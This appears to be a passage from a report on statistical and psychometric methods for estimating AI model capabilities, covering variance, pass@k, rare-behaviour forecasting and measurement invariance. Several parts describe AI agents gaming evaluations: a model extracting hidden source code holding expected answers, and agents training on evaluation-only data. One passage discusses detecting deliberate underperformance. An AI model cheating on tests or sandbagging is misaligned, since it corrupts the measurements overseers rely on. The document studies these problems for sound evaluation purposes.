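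A steady average can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an agent under the same setup, in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A work record usually contains one attempt at each task, so it can't show which tasks have unstable results.

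In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

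### Average and best-of-many performance

The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and *k* = 10, it equals (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 0.81, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 19%. The average success rate is still 2%.

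The average is the right measure for a user who takes the first answer. Pass@k suits a user who can try repeatedly and recognise a success, for example by running the code. If the user can't check the answers, one right answer among ten may be no more useful than a guess. For users who need the model to succeed every time, Bjarnason and colleagues also report pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

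Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others. With ten attempts per task, A solves 97% of tasks at least once but almost never solves a task on all ten attempts. B solves only 30% of tasks at least once, but it solves those on every attempt.

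Real agents fall in between. The set-up that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of issues at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every issue had been equally hard for it, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Much of the uncertainty after a single run is therefore about which issues the agent can solve reliably.

Choosing the best of several attempts can produce a better result without showing which agent is better. In the flight-delay study, the best of three rule-abiding attempts was typically a clear improvement on a single attempt, but three runs were not enough to rank the agents. Someone could also report the best result as if it were typical. Messing estimates that if one judge with one set of instructions decides the matches, a developer who tests 27 variants and publishes the best could gain 56 rating points from chance alone. Averaging over three judges and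 five wordings of the instructions reduces the estimated gain to 32 points.

### Rare capabilities

If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A behaviour with probability 0.1% appears at least once in 26% of samples of 300 outputs and in 95% of samples of 3,000. If 300 independent outputs contain no success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. That limit may not be reassuring, because someone who can check the answers and make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success with a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

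Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. Mistakes at that rate seem unlikely here, since the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. An evaluator should still read the flagged answers.

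Angell and colleagues also estimated these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/50 of an answer. The method requires access to the model's weights. An evaluator might use it to estimate how often a model succeeds at a difficult task when successes are rare, if some alteration makes them more common.

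Taking more samples from one prompt doesn't show what a different prompt might produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely the most effective of many prompts is to produce a given output. They measure the output's probability for each prompt in a small set and see how the highest probabilities rise with the number of prompts. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the output probability exceeded by only one prompt in *n*.

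Suppose Q is 10^−4 for 100 prompts and 10^−3 for 1,000. Ignoring its minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it should be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A developer could therefore anticipate a problem that had not appeared with any prompt in the small set.

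Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For instructions on making dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right value, and 34% were too low. The fit uses only the ten highest probabilities, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the small set. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source. That assumption fails if attackers adapt their prompts or users start giving the model new kinds of work.

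### Outputs that come in clusters

All these limits assume independent samples, but work records usually come in clusters. One person's transcripts tend to resemble each other because the person has the same skills, projects and habits throughout. If each cluster contains *m* outputs and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of

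1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 transcripts from 10 users and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the transcripts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Collecting more from the same users hardly helps, since even a million transcripts would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. Ten transcripts from each of 100 users would be equivalent to about 526. At the same correlation, Deng's 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff would be equivalent to about 69, at least for conclusions about people other than those seven.

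Test questions can also form clusters. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. He advises evaluators to report the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Near-unconstrained samples also form clusters when thousands of them share a few openings.

The remedy is to treat each cluster as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings. It calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole questions at random, with all their wordings, rather than individual answers. An evaluator can do the same with users, but with only seven users the interval will still be rough.

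### Prompt wording

Earlier studies found that a prompt's wording could greatly change a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In another 2024 study, Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring, which rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and concluded that modern models are more robust than earlier work suggested. Messing's MMLU results show how scoring can produce this effect. Under four wordings, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers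 ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded this wording, but counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

*Brittlebench* (2026) argues the opposite, that leading models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. In its example, however, typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. A drop of that size can change the ranking of closely matched models but would rarely change a conclusion about whether a model has a capability.

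Free writing seems to be more sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which has judges score the novelty of models' writing, tried six wordings of its prompt. The average for Mistral Large 4 ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, and no other model's average moved further from its score on the original wording. Some of this may be chance, because each new wording had only ten responses per model. More flexible answer matching can't remove the effect, because a new wording can change how the model interprets the task. Rare outputs are more sensitive still. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

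### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimates come from the same runs and differ only in how METR scored the cheating.

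| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard interval is eight times its lower end. More runs would narrow each interval but wouldn't show which scoring rule is right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

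METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Rule-breaking distorts best-of-many scores more than averages. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages. An evaluator who wants the best result should therefore check the runs for rule-breaking first.

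### What to report

Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than one in four say whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. For an estimate of capability, the evaluator should report:

- the number of outputs, tasks and runs per task;
- the number of clusters, such as users, projects or prompts, and the size of the largest;
- every prompt wording tried, including rejected ones, with its score;
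- the model version, temperature, length limit, tools and budget, and whether any service could have returned stored answers;
- the score from each judge as well as the average;
- the average success rate and, where repeated attempts are realistic, pass@k with its value of *k*;
- for a behaviour that never appeared, the number of independent samples and the resulting upper limit;
- a 95% interval, with the sources of variation it includes;
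- the score under each reasonable rule for cheating, refusals and cut-off answers.

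## What carries over from clinical and psychometric measurement

Clinicians and education researchers were estimating people's ability from indirect evidence long before anyone tried it with language models. They use how a person reads aloud, speaks or writes, together with facts such as years of schooling. They follow the same basic method as the transcript study, fitting an equation to people of known ability and then applying it to someone whose ability is unknown.

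### Intelligence before an illness

After a head injury or the onset of dementia, a neuropsychologist can measure a patient's current IQ but rarely has an earlier score to compare it with. A score of 100 may be normal for one patient and a serious decline for another. The neuropsychologist therefore estimates the patient's premorbid IQ, meaning their IQ before the injury or illness, and treats the difference between the estimate and the current score as a measure of the damage.

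The best-known tool for estimating a patient's IQ before illness is the National Adult Reading Test (NART), first published in Britain in 1982. The patient reads aloud 50 irregular words, such as "psalm", whose spelling is a poor guide to their pronunciation, and the psychologist counts the errors. An equation fitted to data from healthy people converts the number of errors into an estimated IQ. Lichtwark (2011) explains in *Estimating Premorbid IQ in New Zealand* that reading ability is closely related to intelligence and usually survives mild or moderate dementia better than memory or arithmetic does. Irregular words also depend on earlier knowledge, because a reader can't work out their pronunciation on the spot.

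These equations are much more accurate in some samples than in others. In British research that Lichtwark reviews, NART errors explained 66% of the variance in healthy people's IQs, and 73% when the researchers added age, sex, education and occupation. In an Australian sample of 111 healthy adults, the errors explained only 39%, and adding age, sex and education raised this to 47%.

Grober and Sliwinski (1991), in *Development and validation of a model for estimating premorbid verbal intelligence*, used an American version of the test to predict verbal IQ from reading errors and years of education in older people without dementia. They checked the equation by double cross-validation, fitting it on each half of a sample and testing it on the other half. They then applied it to people with mild dementia, whose estimated earlier IQ was at least 10 points above their current IQ. Fewer than 10%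 of the people without dementia had a gap that large. The estimated earlier IQ of the people with dementia was no different from that of the people without it, as one would expect if the disease had spared their reading.

Given that figure, the chance that a person with a large gap has dementia depends on how common dementia is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have dementia and all 50 show a large gap. If 9% of the 950 healthy people show one too, then about 86 of the 136 people with a large gap are healthy.

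An evaluator could look for deliberate underperformance in a similar way, by checking whether a model's transcripts imply much more capability than its test scores do. This would require a feature of the text that stays intact when a model deliberately underperforms, as the ability to read irregular words does in early dementia. Nobody seems to have identified such a feature.

### Clinicians compared with an equation

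Crawford, Millar and Milne (2001), in *Estimating premorbid IQ from demographic variables*, tested whether experts need an equation at all. They gave a full IQ test to 60 healthy adults aged 16 to 82. Eight clinical psychologists with extensive experience of such assessments then estimated each person's IQ from age, sex, education and occupation. The competing equation came from an earlier sample of 200 people:

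IQ = 87.14 − 5.21 × class + 1.78 × years of education + 0.18 × age

Occupational class runs from 1 (professional) to 5 (unskilled). A 40-year-old in class 2 with 16 years of education gets an estimate of 112, and a 40-year-old in class 5 with 10 years gets 86.

The equation's estimates correlated at 0.76 with the measured IQs, while the clinicians' correlations averaged 0.64 and none exceeded 0.70. The equation's average estimate was within a third of a point of the average measured IQ. The average estimates of four of the eight clinicians were significantly off, the worst by 7.5 points. All eight tended to give older people lower estimates, even though IQ scores already allow for age.

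Crawford and colleagues suggest that the equation did better partly because it gives each predictor the best weight, whereas people are bad at combining several predictors. Clinicians also see far more patients than healthy people during their careers. A language model judge could have a similar disadvantage if its training data included little text from models as new as the target.

In the transcript study, judges comparing transcripts beat an equation based on 13 counted features. The judges had much more information than the equation because they read whole transcripts, whereas Crawford's clinicians had little more information than the equation they were compared with. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. The pairwise method also uses an equation to produce the final estimate and correct for how sensitive the judge is. Crawford and colleagues recommend a similar division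 of labour, in which the clinician starts from the equation's estimate and adjusts it for information the equation lacks, such as an illness that kept somebody out of school.

Researchers can't go back and measure a patient's premorbid IQ, so they have to validate their estimation equations on healthy people. Evaluators of AI models can usually check their estimate by giving the target model hard tasks later.

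### Regression to the mean

The IQs in Crawford's sample ranged from 71 to 140, but the equation's estimates ranged only from 82 to 126. Estimates narrow like this whenever the predictor is imperfectly related to what it predicts.

Let *z* be a person's IQ in standard deviations from the mean, and let *x* be the predictor on the same kind of scale. If their correlation is *r*, the prediction *bx* has a mean squared error of

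1 − 2*br* + *b*²

This is smallest when *b* = *r*, so the best prediction is *rx*. Now consider only people with a particular IQ. If the relationship is linear, their average value of *x* is *rz*, and their average estimate is therefore *r* × *rz*, or *r*²*z*. On the IQ scale, where the mean is 100,

average estimate = 100 + *r*² × (IQ − 100)

With a correlation of 0.7, people with an IQ of 130 get an average estimate of 114.7, and people with an IQ of 70 get 85.3.

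| Correlation | Variance explained | Average estimate at IQ 130 | Average estimate at IQ 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 107.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 114.7 | 85.3 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 119.2 | 80.8 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 124.3 | 75.7 |

Lichtwark points out that these errors may lead to patients getting the wrong rehabilitation or an unjust verdict in court. If a brain injury lowers somebody's IQ from 130 to 115, a typical estimate at a correlation of 0.7 would show no change. A healthy person whose IQ has always been 70 would seem to have lost 15 points.

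Lichtwark found this pattern in 86 healthy New Zealanders who took three reading tests and a full IQ test. All three reading tests overestimated low IQs and underestimated high ones, and new equations fitted to the same people were only marginally better. A comparison of five regression methods in 150 neurologically normal adults found that the methods based only on demographics were the most prone to this error. Spinks, McKirgan and colleagues (2009), in *IQ estimate smackdown*, note that researchers tacitly accept that such estimates work best within one standard deviation of the mean.

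Some equations can't produce extreme estimates. Van der Linde and Bright (2024), in *The prediction limits of the National Adult Reading Test*, calculated the highest and lowest IQs that 13 versions of the test can give. With the original version, even a person who misreads every word gets an estimate above the actual IQs of about a fifth of the population. The French, Japanese and New Zealand versions can't give an IQ in the top 5%. Longer tests don't necessarily cover a wider range, since a 17-word version covers 59 IQ points and the original 50-word version covers 41.

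Van der Linde and Bright attribute the problem to fitting a straight line, and propose curves or bent lines instead. These could help where a test is too easy or too hard for some people. But the derivation above shows that estimates shrink towards the mean even when a straight line is exactly right, so a better curve can't remove the problem. A newer reading test, the Test of Premorbid Functioning, already uses a curve, and it still underestimated about a third of the high performers in a study they cite.

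Among all the people who receive an estimate of 115, the average IQ is 115, so in that sense the estimates are unbiased. They are biased when the evaluator has other reasons to think a case is exceptional, as is usual with a new model from a leading developer. Suppose the reference models have a mean ability of 0.8, the target's true ability is 2.0, and the signal's correlation with ability is 0.7. The average estimate for such a target would be 0.8 + 0.49 × 1.2 = 1.39, more than half a unit too low. An evaluator checking whether a model has passed a danger threshold would therefore tend to miss the models that have.

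One can avoid the shrinkage by predicting the signal from ability and then solving for ability. In the IQ example, this means estimating *z* as *x*/*r* instead of *rx*. People with an IQ of 130 then get an average estimate of 130, but the typical error at a correlation of 0.7 rises from 10.7 points to 15.3. Pairwise judging works in this direction when it divides the log odds by the judge's sensitivity, although its prior then brings back some of the shrinkage. Methods that use ratings, embeddings or counted features predict ability directly, so their estimates shrink. Neither direction helps if the target produces a new kind of text, as with the first reasoning models in early 2025.

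### Spontaneous speech

Speech therapists often record a child talking during play or retelling a story. They transcribe the recording, measure things like average utterance length and the number of different words, and compare the results with those of other children of the same age. Researchers looking for signs of dementia commonly ask people to describe a picture. They measure pauses, vague words such as "thing", and how much of the picture each person mentions. They usually check these measures against a clinical diagnosis or a score on a standard cognitive test.

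Picture description is less spontaneous than it sounds, which makes it more useful. Everyone sees the same scene, so leaving out an obvious part of it is informative. A model that continues the word "Actually," has no such scene to describe. A diagnosis is also a simpler criterion than a level of ability. A measure that separates patients from healthy people might rank the healthy people poorly. Similarly, a text feature that separates very weak models from very strong ones might not distinguish between two strong ones.

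### Essays

Automated essay scoring is a more familiar way to get numbers from text. Developers train a program on essays that teachers have graded, then check how closely its grades match the teachers' grades on new essays. The criterion is the quality of the essay, so a good match shows that the program can score writing, but it doesn't show whether the scores reflect how well the writer reasons on other tasks.

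*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used children's essays to predict a criterion measured separately, their scores on ability tests. The children were in a British study of people born in a single week of 1958. At age eleven, they wrote essays of about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25" and took tests of reading, mathematics, and verbal and non-verbal ability. Wolfram turned 10,511 essays into embeddings and more than 500 measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors. He trained a combination of several prediction methods on data from most of the children, then used it to predict the test scores of the rest.

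In the 3,399 children with the necessary data, the essays explained 57% of the variance in general cognitive ability. Teacher assessments explained 62%, genetic data 15%, and all three together 70%. The full text model often explained five to ten times as much as essay length alone, and embeddings did nearly as well as all the text features combined.

These results correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, similar to that of Crawford's equation, which is impressive for 250 words that nobody collected as an intelligence test. They are a good reason to take text seriously as evidence of ability. But the task was easier than estimating a model's capability from free text, because the children all wrote on the same theme, they were the same age, and there were thousands of them. Embeddings did much worse in the transcript study, where the regression had seven or eight reference models to learn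 from.

The essays also measured some traits better than others, explaining 59% of the variance in reading at age eleven, 37% in non-verbal ability and 8% in motivation at school. Text can also carry information about a writer's circumstances. In earlier research that Wolfram describes, admission essays from 60,000 applicants to the University of California explained up to 49% of the variance in scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, and 16% of the variance in household income. Similarly, a model's text can reflect its developer's house style.

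Wolfram's results come from one British cohort, and he says they might not apply to today's pupils. They also don't show which qualities of an essay indicate ability.

High agreement between human graders doesn't guarantee that a judge model will be reliable on the same texts. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines many studies of models grading short answers, found that the items human graders disagree on aren't necessarily the ones models grade badly. Models can also struggle with items that people grade consistently, especially when the grader has to work out the meaning of a child's messy writing.

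### People and models as test-takers

An IQ score has meaning because the test's publisher has given the test to a large sample of a defined population. The current Wechsler adult test has norms for 13 age groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, ask what the corresponding population of models would be and find no settled answer. Researchers don't even agree on whether a model counts as one individual or a population of possible personas. On a typical item response scale, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of whichever models the researchers used for calibration.

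Human norms also last much longer than norms for AI models. Average IQ on an unchanged test has risen by about 0.3 points a year, so a norm takes some 50 years to drift by one standard deviation. In the transcript study, using science reference models that were half a year older nearly doubled the error.

AI models are also less independent of one another than human test takers are. Two strangers taking an IQ test provide two separate pieces of evidence about how the test works. Sühr and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few original models.

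Standard administration is easier with models than with people, because software can present every item the same way, but it is harder to say which way is fair. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on a text version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. With eight options to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. Either format could serve as a standard test, but the choice between them changes which model scores higher.

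Neuropsychologists check effort by including tasks so easy that anyone who fails them probably isn't trying. This works less well for models, because they can fail tasks that people find trivial. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored about 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version without any record of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a full record and averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, though nothing suggests that it was holding back. However, an evaluator can train a model to do its best, which a clinician can't do with a patient.

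How stable a model's capability is depends on whether the test-taker is one version of the model or a series of versions. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* summarises evidence that human cognitive ability fluctuates in toddlers and becomes highly stable by adolescence. A fixed version of a model is more stable than any person because its parameters don't change between runs, even though its answers do. But developers replace versions within months, and each replacement needs a new estimate.

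Models have their greatest advantage over people in repeated testing. People remember questions, so a psychologist who repeats a test measures practice along with ability. An evaluator can run a model thousands of times from the same state, and no run affects the next. The evaluator can also change one word of a question, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect. But a model may have practiced on the test questions during training, and outsiders often can't find out whether it did. Sühr and colleagues mention a possible remedy, training all the models on the test task before comparing them. This makes their preparation more equal, but the models being tested are then different from the ones people use.

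### When the same score means different things

A comparison between groups is fair only if the test works the same way in both. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues use, scores *X* on a test of a trait ξ are invariant for a group *g* if

F(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ = *y*)

for every level *y* of the trait, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once you know somebody's level of the trait, knowing their group tells you nothing more about how they will score. In a simple linear model, the score on item *i* is

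*X*_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is the item's baseline, λ_i is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and ε_i is noise. Invariance fails if α or λ differs between groups. For example, an arithmetic problem might require counting the letters in a word. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it may do worse than a child who is equally good at arithmetic. In that case, the item has a lower baseline α for models.

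Similar average scores can't establish invariance. Personality questionnaires reverse some of their items, so agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3, which is close to a typical human score. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

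Most direct tests of invariance have used questionnaires of this kind, and models have mostly failed the tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models agreed with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers didn't fit the five-trait personality structure found in people, even where the usual measure of consistency between items looked acceptable. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Reliability was moderate, but according to Sühr and colleagues' summary, the models' ranks on the tests did not match their ranks on practical tasks.

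These failures don't show that ability tests fail too, because an ability test has right answers and a model can't pass it by agreeing with everything. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also warns that a poor fit may come from the research method, so it doesn't prove that the trait is absent. For ability, it matters more whether the same items are hard for people and models.

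The evidence is mixed on whether the problems humans rate as harder are also harder for models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* compared difficulties estimated from models' answers with the five human-assigned levels in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The typical difficulty rose with the level, with exceptions such as the easiest geometry problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found, across several datasets, that most human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to what models found hard. Question length and the number of reasoning steps were somewhat more strongly related to it in some datasets.

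In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more human judgments got right. The 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments missed and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people missed. The researchers read these cases and found no single explanation. How hard people find a puzzle may therefore be a reasonable guide to how hard it is for weaker models, but a poor one for the strongest.

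People and models can also fail the same task for different reasons. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box task, people did nearly perfectly once they had a record of their moves, so their main difficulty had been remembering. Several models had the record and still did badly with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. The researchers conclude that models struggle to use information they already have. That is plausible for the strongest models, which mostly made errors in keeping track of the boxes, but GPT-5's improvement could equally mean that it had trouble reading the picture. Only 11 people took part, and every model received its full history, so the test couldn't have shown a memory failure in the models.

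A right answer can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes evidence that leading reasoning models such as o3 reach human-level accuracy while often relying on shortcuts the test's designers didn't intend. A high score on a reasoning test supports many other predictions about a person because psychologists have spent a century checking them. Evaluators have to check each prediction again for models.

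Asking a model how hard a problem would be for people doesn't work either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models' difficulty estimates agreed more with each other but were no closer to students' actual results.

### Adopting the methods without the tests

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that AI evaluation should adopt psychometrics, and adaptive testing in particular. In an adaptive test, each answer determines which item comes next. A model that keeps failing hard items doesn't need harder ones, so the test can concentrate on items near the limit of its ability. The savings could be large, since running one model on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, can take over 4,000 hours of computing or cost $10,000. In one study they cite, 100 selected items were enough to accurately estimate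 a model's score on all of MMLU.

They also point out that psychometric analysis can find bad items. If weaker models solve an item more often than stronger ones, the item is probably flawed. In one reading test, the item that did worst on this measure asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and the answer key said that demand for better housing had increased.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want tests designed for AI from the start, with traits that make sense for models, but they recommend building these tests with standard psychometric tools, including factor analysis and invariance checks. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already argued for psychometric principles and also opposed simply reusing human tests.

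The two sides agree about more than their titles suggest, but they disagree about whether the methods have anything stable to measure. Zhuang and colleagues argue that item response theory can estimate a model's ability because that ability stays the same during a short test, even if the model's answers vary. Sühr and colleagues reply, in effect, that a score on such a scale is only as meaningful as the population behind it, and that models may change too fast to have one. They also doubt that benchmarks are invariant even between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law would raise its average considerably without making it more intelligent in general.

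Zhuang and colleagues have the stronger case when the evaluator is testing a single model version on a well-defined skill, where the ability is fixed and the evaluator can collect as many answers as necessary. Sühr and colleagues are more convincing on comparisons across generations of models, where capability estimates from transcripts have had the largest errors. Adaptive testing is of little direct use with unprompted outputs, because it gains its efficiency by choosing the next item.

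Invariance checks are more useful, and an evaluator can apply them to any method that scores text. For pairwise judging, the evaluator would estimate the judge's sensitivity separately in two groups of reference models, such as those with long and short reasoning. If sensitivity is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, the same record of wins implies twice as large a lead in ability in the second group, so a single equation for both would be wrong. Eight reference models are too few for this check, because two groups of four have only six pairs each. The 48 models that the transcript study lists for science and mathematics might be enough if the evaluator compared models across periods as well as within them.
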